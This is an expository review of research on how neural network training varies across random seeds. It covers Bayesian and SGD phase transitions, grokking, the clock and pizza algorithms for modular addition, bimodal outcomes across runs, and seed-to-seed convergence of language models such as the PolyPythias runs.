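The switch from pentagon to hexagon is a Bayesian transition, which happens as the number of examples grows. During a training run, the number of examples is usually fixed, so the free energy gives one ranking of the solutions for the whole run. This ranking doesn't predict whether or when the network will move from one solution to another. Chen and colleagues separately studied the moves that happen during training, which they call dynamical transitions.

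They trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting each run near a square to make transitions easier to observe. About a quarter of the 30 seeds produced a transition. In these runs, the loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop, as in the Bayesian transitions.

But the runs didn't all take the same route. Some reached a pentagon, while others ended at different versions of the square, including some with one or more corners that no longer responded to any input. None moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon is far more probable with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues say this move may be possible but very unlikely at each step, and that in general a high barrier or a long distance could prevent SGD from following a Bayesian transition.

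They conclude that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker, one-way link called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some number of examples. Their calculations supported this for most of the observed transitions and were inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is right, it only limits which moves are possible, and several routes can satisfy it.

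### Later tests

Grokking is a useful test case because the network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, often suddenly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies it in two-layer networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The paper derives formulas for the learning coefficient and finds that it is lower for the generalising solution than for the memorising one.

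Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so which one is more probable depends on the coefficient λ. If the losses and constants are equal, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is n, the number of training examples, raised to the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 10, the generalising solution would be 10³⁰ times as probable. SGD can still stay at the memorising solution for a long time, so Cullen and colleagues treat the timing of the move to the generalising solution as a separate question that depends on the optimizer. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the onset of generalisation, but they did not derive the delay from it.

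Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the delay. He hypothesised that its logarithm depends linearly on the change in free energy between the two solutions. He trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 168 grokked. The slope had the expected sign, but the fit was poor. In a second experiment, with 60 toy models of superposition, even the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

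Freidlin–Wentzell theory suggests why the fit might be poor. The time needed to leave a minimum depends mainly on the height of the barrier, not on how much lower the next minimum is. Lakkapragada measured the free energy only before and after the transition. He leaves it to future work to find a way to estimate the barrier.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports transitions in reinforcement learning in which performance improves quickly while the estimated coefficient rises. It calls the link between Bayesian learning and the stages of SGD training a conjecture. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) also notes that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

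Researchers can still use the learning coefficient without assuming that SGD samples from the posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. The coefficient then describes the landscape around a point that the run has already reached, and researchers have plotted it over training to look for stages in the development of transformers. To learn whether those stages are typical, they would have to compare the curves from many seeds.

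## What happens when a task has several solutions?

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. This is hard to check in large networks because nobody can read their millions of weights as an algorithm. But researchers have worked out how some networks solve small arithmetic tasks, so they can test whether networks that reach perfect accuracy in different training runs also compute the answers in the same way.

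### The clock and the pizza

On a 12-hour clock, modular addition gives 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. These networks turn each number into an embedding, a list of values that they learn during training. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely, the embeddings lay on circles:

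E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/n

Here n is the number at which counting wraps around, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. An ordinary clock has n = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive hours are 30 degrees apart.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the two angles. To do this, the network multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings:

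cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b−c), which is highest for the correct answer. For 10 + 3, the angles of 300 and 90 degrees add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

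The average for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1. Their average lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees, but doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find the nearest line. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

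The network can double the angle approximately without multiplying anything, because:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. Using this approximation for both coordinates turns (0.25, 0.07) into (0.18, 0.09), which points at 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other hour. The score for each answer c is then roughly:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is the length of the average. It is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums.

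Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network had 91.4% accuracy and a clock network had 100%. For a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

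### Which algorithm appears?

The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention can provide. Zhong and colleagues found the clock in a transformer with ordinary attention and the pizza in one with constant attention, which treats all inputs alike. They then mixed the two kinds:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

M is the network's own table of attention weights, J is a table of ones, and α is the attention rate. Among networks of the same width, the learned algorithm switched sharply from the pizza to the clock as α increased. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less.

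The seed seems to matter too. With full attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza network "after several tries", so other runs with these settings presumably gave something else. Because their main experiment drew a new attention rate for every run, it shows where each algorithm dominates, but not how often two seeds lead to different algorithms under the same settings.

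The clock and the pizza are the best-understood solutions, but they may not be the most common, because many successful networks didn't clearly match either one. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums had clearly circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The embeddings of other networks formed lines or more complicated curves, although some of these networks still had the pizza's output pattern.

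The two algorithms can also appear at different times in the same run. In one network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. Zhong and colleagues also found temporary structures in a network with constant attention. After 600 epochs, it had an extra circle that helped with nearly opposite numbers, and removing it lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In a fully trained pizza network, removing all such circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. We may therefore learn little about the path of training from the final weights, though these observations come from single networks.

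### One algorithm or many?

Even two pizza networks can use different frequencies, and we can see why the seed determines them by relabelling the numbers. If we multiply every number by 17 and wrap around at 59, correct sums stay correct, because 17(a + b) = 17a + 17b. A circle with frequency 17 in the old labels has frequency 1 in the new ones. Since 59 is prime, we can turn any frequency into frequency 1 this way. Every frequency is therefore equally likely to appear if the starting embeddings are independent draws from one distribution and the training examples are chosen at random.

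There are 29 different frequencies, because k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle. A network that uses three of them has 3,654 possible combinations, none of which is typical. The random start determines which combination the network learns, just as it determines which of several equally fast exits from a saddle the network takes.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider class of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the ways of shuffling a few objects. They describe an algorithm that represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. In the clock algorithm, these matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues report that networks consistently learn this algorithm, but that the exact circuits (the parts of the network that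 carry it out) and the order in which they develop are arbitrary. They call this "mixed evidence" for universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits for similar tasks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, the pizza and other known solutions are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, for example, we can add 10 and 3 using only remainders:

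- **Division by 3:** the remainders are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer is 1, 4, 7 or 10.
- **Division by 4:** the remainders are 2 and 3, which add up to 5 and leave 1, so the answer is 1, 5 or 9.

Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given factor form a coset. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a neuron can use an approximate coset instead. With a frequency of 17, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours on a circle of 59 positions, because 17 × 7 is one step more than two full turns. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and slightly less to 14 and 45. Each frequency gives a different set of candidates, and the correct answer has the highest total score across the frequencies.

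McCracken and colleagues prove that a few random frequencies are usually enough. With m frequencies, the correct answer's score is more than δm above every other score, with probability at least ρ, if:

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, this gives 6 frequencies for n = 59 and 9 for n = 5,900. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues tested simpler networks and transformers with both kinds of attention, each with one to four layers. They could usually replace the neurons' summed inputs with simple waves without lowering accuracy, although later transformer layers needed a richer mixture of waves.

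*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, compares hundreds of circuits and goes further. It concludes that networks with uniform attention and networks with trainable attention use geometrically equivalent representations, and therefore that the clock and pizza networks do not have distinct circuits.

Whether successful runs found the same solution depends on how finely we describe it:

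| Level of description | Do successful runs agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, all are correct |
| Several frequencies that together single out the answer | Yes, in the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Clock or pizza | Not always, according to Zhong and colleagues, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject the distinction |
| Particular frequencies | No, these depend on the seed |

McCracken and colleagues' account is more useful than a description vague enough to fit any two networks, because it predicts how many frequencies a network needs, whereas a network that memorised every sum would need none. But it doesn't cover all the differences between networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used about n/2 frequencies, while adding an embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, for reasons McCracken and colleagues don't know.

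Even the general account of group tasks is disputed. McCracken et al. report that Stander et al. later found circuits based on cosets in networks trained on permutations, which contradicts Chughtai et al.'s algorithm. McCracken et al. conjecture that approximate cosets will explain all group tasks, but they haven't tested groups of intermediate complexity.

Most of this evidence concerns trained networks rather than their training trajectories. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the circular structure typically becomes visible in the last layer before the embeddings settle.

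### A map of training

To compare whole runs without knowing the algorithm, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics:

- **Size and spread of the weights:** the average L1 and L2 norms (based on the sums of absolute values and of squares), their ratio, and the mean, median and variance.
- **Biases:** the mean, median and variance.
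- **Weight matrices:** the average trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the average largest singular value (how much a matrix can stretch its input), the ratio of these two, and the mean and variance of all singular values.

They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats training as a series of jumps between a few hidden states. The probability of the next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces statistics with its own normal distribution. If sₜ is the state at checkpoint t and zₜ the list of statistics, the probability of a run, given its first state, is:

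p(z₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) p(z₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂) p(z₃ | s₃) × …

The Baum–Welch algorithm fits the model by alternating between estimating which state each checkpoint belongs to and updating the probabilities. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises complexity, using 20% of the runs as a test set. Drawing the states as points and the observed jumps as arrows gives a map of training.

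They trained networks from 40 random seeds on each of four tasks. In modular addition, a one-layer transformer learned to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113. In sparse parities, a small network learned which 3 of 40 bits determine the answer. The other two tasks were classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and classifying small photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). They also analysed five existing training runs of a language model.

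All 40 runs of each image classifier followed a single route through the map. By the earlier formula, other routes could still occur in up to about 7% of runs. The maps for modular addition and sparse parities had forks. In modular addition, every run began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, others went through state 2, and others through states 5 and 2. The direct runs learned to generalise fastest, and some runs took thousands of epochs longer than others.

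Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and more time in it goes with later convergence. To test this, they used linear regression to predict each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state:

| Task | Map | Variance in convergence time explained |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forks | 98% |
| Sparse parities | Forks | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | One route | 9% |
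| MNIST | One route | 5% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | One route | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forks | 91% |

Part of this fit is automatic, because a run that converges late has to spend more time in the states before convergence. The regression describes finished runs and doesn't forecast how long a new run will take.

The last two rows show that forks depend on the training set-up as well as the task. Adding layer normalization and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster and removed the forks. Batch normalization and residual connections make training smoother, and removing them from the CIFAR-100 network created a fork. Of the 40 runs, 29 took the fast branch, converging after about 3,500 steps on average, and 12 took the slow branch, averaging about 7,300 steps. These counts add up to more than 40 because a run could take both branches.

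### Is a detour a different path or only a delay?

In the two-weight network, run B followed the same curve as run A, but later. A run that is only slower should pass through the same states as a fast one and stay longer in some of them. A detour passes through a state that other runs skip, so it looks like a different path.

But the model can also show a detour when a run is merely slow. In modular addition, the L2 norm was 0.59 standard deviations below its starting level in state 2 and 1.68 below in state 3. State 2 may lie partway along the direct route, with fast runs passing through too quickly for the model to assign them to it. The route through state 5 is harder to explain this way, because the norm there was 2.08 standard deviations below the start, so it fell below its state 3 level and then rose again.

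Hu and colleagues also standardised the statistics separately for each run, so two runs can have the same norms in the same order but end up in different states because one is slower. Suppose a norm drops suddenly from 10 to 5. The starting value is 1 standard deviation above the run's average if the drop happens halfway through the recorded checkpoints, but 2 standard deviations above it if the drop happens a fifth of the way through.

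Some detours in the destabilised image classifier look more like delays. A run could enter the slow branch, return to the starting state and then take the fast branch. This suggests that the run rejoined the usual route, although its predictions or features might still have differed.

We also don't know whether the detours in modular addition led to the same solution. Hu and colleagues didn't check which algorithm or frequencies each run ended with, and their statistics left out the embeddings, where the circles are. Including the embeddings might not have helped, because relabelling the numbers can change the frequencies but only rearranges the embeddings, so their norms, averages and variances stay the same. Comparing runs at equal progress and then reading the frequencies from their final weights would better distinguish a delay from a different path or solution.

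### When outcomes fall into groups

All successful runs on modular addition give the same answers, but in some other tasks, solutions that agree on the training data give different answers on new kinds of input. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models on such tasks, each with a different random seed, and found that the models' scores often fell into two separate groups.

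One task was turning statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but incorrect rule moves the first auxiliary verb. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used only sentences where the two rules give different results. A network scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one.

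The training data also contained statements for the network to copy, some with a nested structure that favoured the correct rule and others that favoured the simpler one. Zhao and colleagues trained networks from 80 random seeds on each mixture. When 10% of these statements favoured the correct rule, some networks scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the simpler one.

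Networks with more layers also applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which one. When 90% of the statements favoured the correct rule, the scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether transformers could handle longer problems than they were trained on. They trained 200 seeds of each model size on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained another 250 seeds of each size to count in sequences of up to 30 and tested them on sequences of 60. At many sizes, the scores again split into a high group and a low group.

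These groups can make a skill seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a researcher trains only one network of each size, the score jumps when one network falls in the low group and the next largest falls in the high group. But in the addition task, the share of seeds that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually. The exception was at the minimum size of three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs first appeared. They became the majority only at larger sizes, so networks between these sizes could learn the skill but typically didn't.

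All-or-nothing scoring, which marks a whole answer wrong for a single wrong digit, could have created the groups. But Zhao and colleagues still found the groups when they instead took the highest loss on any symbol in each answer and averaged it over the test problems.

They also found groups of training runs in a language model with about 0.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, some of the 80 training runs, each with a different seed, scored almost 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Using a statistical test, they found more than one group in the loss on these questions (p < 0.001) but only one in the loss on the training data.

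The language model runs shared most of their starting weights, so they show less about training each seed from scratch. The other networks were small. Zhao and colleagues also compared scores at the end of training, not paths. Runs that end with different rules must have separated at some point, but the scores don't show when, or whether all runs in a group solved the task in the same way.

### Averages that describe no run

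If a fraction q of runs belongs to a successful group with an average score of S, and the rest have an average of F, the overall mean is:

qS + (1 − q)F

If 70% of networks score 100% and the rest score 0%, the mean is 70%, although no network scores near that. The three-layer networks in the question task also averaged around 70%, but many of them did score close to the average. The mean alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A standard deviation would help, since it is about 46 percentage points in the first case, but a plot of every run's score shows the groups directly.

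The mean score over all runs can also fall while the mean over successful runs rises. In the counting task, widening the network first lowered the overall mean and then raised it. The mean over successful runs rose throughout, so the initial drop came from a smaller share of runs succeeding.

Averaging learning curves causes a similar problem. Suppose every run jumps from 0% to 100% accuracy in a single step, and the jump is equally likely to happen anywhere between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The average curve rises steadily for 4,000 steps, although no single run improves gradually. Lining up the jumps before averaging recovers the shape of a real run if the runs differ only in their timing, but no shift in time will make one average curve describe runs that end in separate groups.

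## Do language models develop in the same way from every seed?

Researchers can train a small arithmetic network hundreds of times, but they train most language models only once because each run costs so much. A circuit or a sudden improvement that appears in that run might not appear with another seed.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Most text could continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

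### Fifty runs of one model family

Pythia, the family whose checkpoints Singh and colleagues compared, originally had one main run at each size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which made 50 runs with the existing five. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the documents. The software shuffled the documents before cutting them into training sequences, so different runs trained on the same text cut in different places.

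The runs developed on much the same schedule. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved mostly after step 1,000, and larger models scored higher. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from a network's internal responses. The probes improved from about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000, whatever the seed. The results show that the runs contained similar amounts of linguistic information at similar times. Because each network had its own probes, they don't show whether the runs stored that information in the same way.

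The hidden Markov method of Hu and colleagues compares the runs' weights by sorting checkpoints into states. With five states, 48 of the 50 runs followed the same route. The table shows when runs of three sizes moved from one state to the next, with the spread between seeds. It leaves out the two runs that took another route.

| Weights | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
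| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In models with 410 million weights, the timing of the states varied widely even among the eight ordinary runs, and Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain why. The order of the states was more regular than their timing. Larger models were not always more regular than smaller ones.

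The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with unusually low accuracy. Both entered the third state too early, well before their accuracy fell, and later returned to an earlier state. Neither run reached a different good solution. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which traces how different kinds of text contribute to learning, also found broadly the same development across seeds, except in seed 3, where it reports that learning failed.

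This supports the view that successful runs follow a typical path, but it doesn't show that failures are rare. With two failures in ten runs, the failure rate could be as high as 51% at 95% confidence.

For the largest models, Van der Wal and colleagues could explain 99% of the variance in final accuracy from the time each run spent in each state. But with ten runs and four independent state counts, such a fit would explain about 44% by chance, and two extreme runs can dominate it. It is more convincing that the two failed runs also stood out in maps fitted only to models with 31, 70 or 160 million weights. Neither result gave an early warning, because reliable predictions needed at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

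### Equal scores, different answers

To find out whether runs with similar accuracy also gave the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. κ is 1 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

On two science tests, κ rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. If each run were right 60% of the time and their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 41%. The runs therefore agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, but they still disagree on more than a third of the questions.

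Agreement between runs was highest when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs first settled on the same wrong default answers. This early agreement may therefore show only that the runs share a simple starting strategy.

The average loss does not show such differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights five times in each of three settings. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source of randomness alone produced almost as much variation as both together, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

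The same experiment found that averaging the predictions of several runs improved the loss, which can happen only if their predictions differ. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 in one context and 0.4 in another, while a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.61. If we average their probabilities, the correct token gets 0.25 in both contexts, and the loss falls to 1.39.

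### When do predictions converge?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed these differences through training. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and compared the full predictions for 4,662 tokens. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models P and Q give every possible next token s the same probability:

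KL(P‖Q) = Σₛ P(s) ln( P(s)/Q(s) )

Suppose the correct next word is "dog" and two models both give it a probability of 0.2. One gives "cat" 0.7 and "horse" 0.1, and the other gives "cat" 0.1 and "horse" 0.7. Their losses are equal, but the KL divergence between them is 1.17.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

| Steps | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens are about equally likely |
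| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Common tokens are more likely, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Models begin to use the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Models use the context better |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. The smallest models never really converged again and ended about as similar as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The later phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, but the earlier phases couldn't be checked because no early checkpoints were available.

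The agreement depended strongly on the word. It levelled off at a high value for frequent tokens, but for infrequent ones the models ended less alike than they had started. Untrained models agree because they all treat every token as about equally likely, and training replaced this with more definite predictions that differed between seeds. The lower agreement therefore doesn't mean that the models had learned nothing about rare words. Predictions also varied more between seeds for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as "the" and "in".

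Rare words have little effect on the average loss. If a group of words makes up 1% of a text and one seed's loss on them is higher by 1, its average loss is only 0.01 higher. This is close to the ordinary variation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

There is a mathematical reason why better models should eventually agree. A model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of text and the model's predictions. If this excess is ε for two models, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far their predictions can differ. The probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ on average by at most:

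√(2ε)

The limit is 0.2 when ε = 0.02, but 1 when ε = 0.5, and a limit of 1 allows any difference. A low loss therefore forces models to agree only when it is close to the best possible. Larger models get closer, which could be why they converge more. The limit applies to the average over contexts, so models can still disagree strongly on rare words.

The early phases fit a simple account in which language models learn the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes work by Chang and colleagues, who compared models of about 124 million weights with simple tables of word-sequence frequencies. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of pairs, and later those of sequences of three, four and five words. Models can agree on the frequencies of common words and pairs because the text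 determines them. Trott speculates that models diverge when they start to generalise in different ways, and that larger models later converge because they approach the same account of the language. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) extends the comparison to other architectures and includes all ten PolyPythias seeds at each size.

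### When do induction heads form?

The slow convergence after step 2,000 begins around the time the models develop induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later says "Marie" again, the head attends to the token after the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely.

This usually takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first adds information to each position about the token just before it, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before. When "Marie" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "Curie".

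Researchers detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head pays to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score.

Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the heads appear abruptly, early in training, in models of many sizes. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for what sets the timing. They varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The score began to rise after about this many steps:

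U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For a batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, it gives 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. With larger batches, the heads therefore appear after fewer steps but more tokens. The formula predicts only when the rise starts, so the heads may become useful somewhat later.

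The predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986. Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion weights, had no significant effect. The amount of repetition in the text affected how quickly the score rose but not when it began to rise. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads did not form.

Most of the results came from a single seed. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six set-ups with two more seeds each, and the timing varied little. Three seeds are too few to rule out an occasional late run, but the formula gives a reason to expect regular timing, because most of the variation comes from the training set-up.

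The order may also come from the task. An induction head has little to match against until previous-token heads exist, just as a network trained on a staircase function can learn some terms only after simpler ones. This would explain why runs share an order even if different heads fill these roles in each run.

### The same time, but different places

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this distinction on heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes and gave every model the same English stories. For a text of n tokens, the score of head h is:

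R = (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ A(i, i−1), with i from 2 to n

A(i, i−1) is the share of token i's attention that the head gives to the previous token. Trott tracked each model's highest head score over 16 checkpoints.

The score rose sharply between about steps 512 and 2,000 in every size of model, though in larger models it started rising slightly earlier and reached higher values. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for different sizes. Any two curves that rise once will be correlated, but if each curve were a single jump and one run jumped one checkpoint later than the other, the correlation would be only about 0.86. Each early checkpoint is about twice as far into training as the one before, so the times at which two seeds' scores rose probably differed by less than a factor of two.

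The heads' positions varied more from seed to seed. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Swapping heads within a layer doesn't change the network's function, but swapping them between layers generally does, so a difference in layer is a difference in how the network does the task. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether the models relied on them.

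Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested whether Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the model with 14 million weights, this ability improved sharply around training steps 1,000 and 2,000, as two heads attended more to the word that settled the meaning. Disabling those heads made the model worse at the task. They also reproduced the developmental analysis across all of the model's seeds. In larger models, several heads appeared to contribute, so disabling one had less effect.

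In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison that covered every head. They trained 50 copies of each small model, with two, four or eight layers, and five of each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run that attended most similarly, measured the cosine between the two heads' attention tables, and averaged it over runs.

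Heads in the first and last layers had close counterparts in other runs, but heads in the middle layers did not. In one eight-layer model, the average match fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper layers, less stable heads were more important to the network than others in the same layer. Heads became considerably more stable when Bali and colleagues used weight decay, so stability depends on the training method as well as the task.

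The scores need a baseline, because two heads can have similar attention tables without doing the same thing. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another divides its attention equally among the current and all earlier tokens. For a text of n tokens, the cosine between their tables is:

√( (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n )

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, so a score of 0.70 on short texts could mean very little. Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as texts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens, and at least part of that fall could come from the measure itself. The measure is harder to blame for the difference between layers, because they used the same texts for every layer.

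They found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable across seeds than individual heads were. The same functions may therefore be distributed differently among the heads while their combined output stays similar. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within a network, and the resulting patterns had a correlation of more than 0.99 across three seeds. The networks therefore had a similar overall layout, but much of the correlation could arise because neighbouring layers usually resemble each other more than distant ones.

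### Stages in the life of a small transformer

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a solution is, and researchers can use it to look for stages in training without choosing a skill in advance. Hoogland and colleagues used it to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. They followed only one seed of the language model, but five seeds of transformers trained on linear regression.

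Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same language model and trained three more with different starting weights and data orders. The model has 3 million weights and two layers with eight attention heads each. Wang and colleagues calculated how each head affects the prediction of a particular token in its context, a quantity they call susceptibility:

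χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The estimate of χ uses small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. φ is the rise in the average loss L due to the head's own weights, and ℓ is the loss on the particular token. If changes that damage the head also tend to hurt the prediction of this token more than average, χ is negative. A negative χ suggests that the head supports the prediction, and a positive χ suggests that the head works against it.

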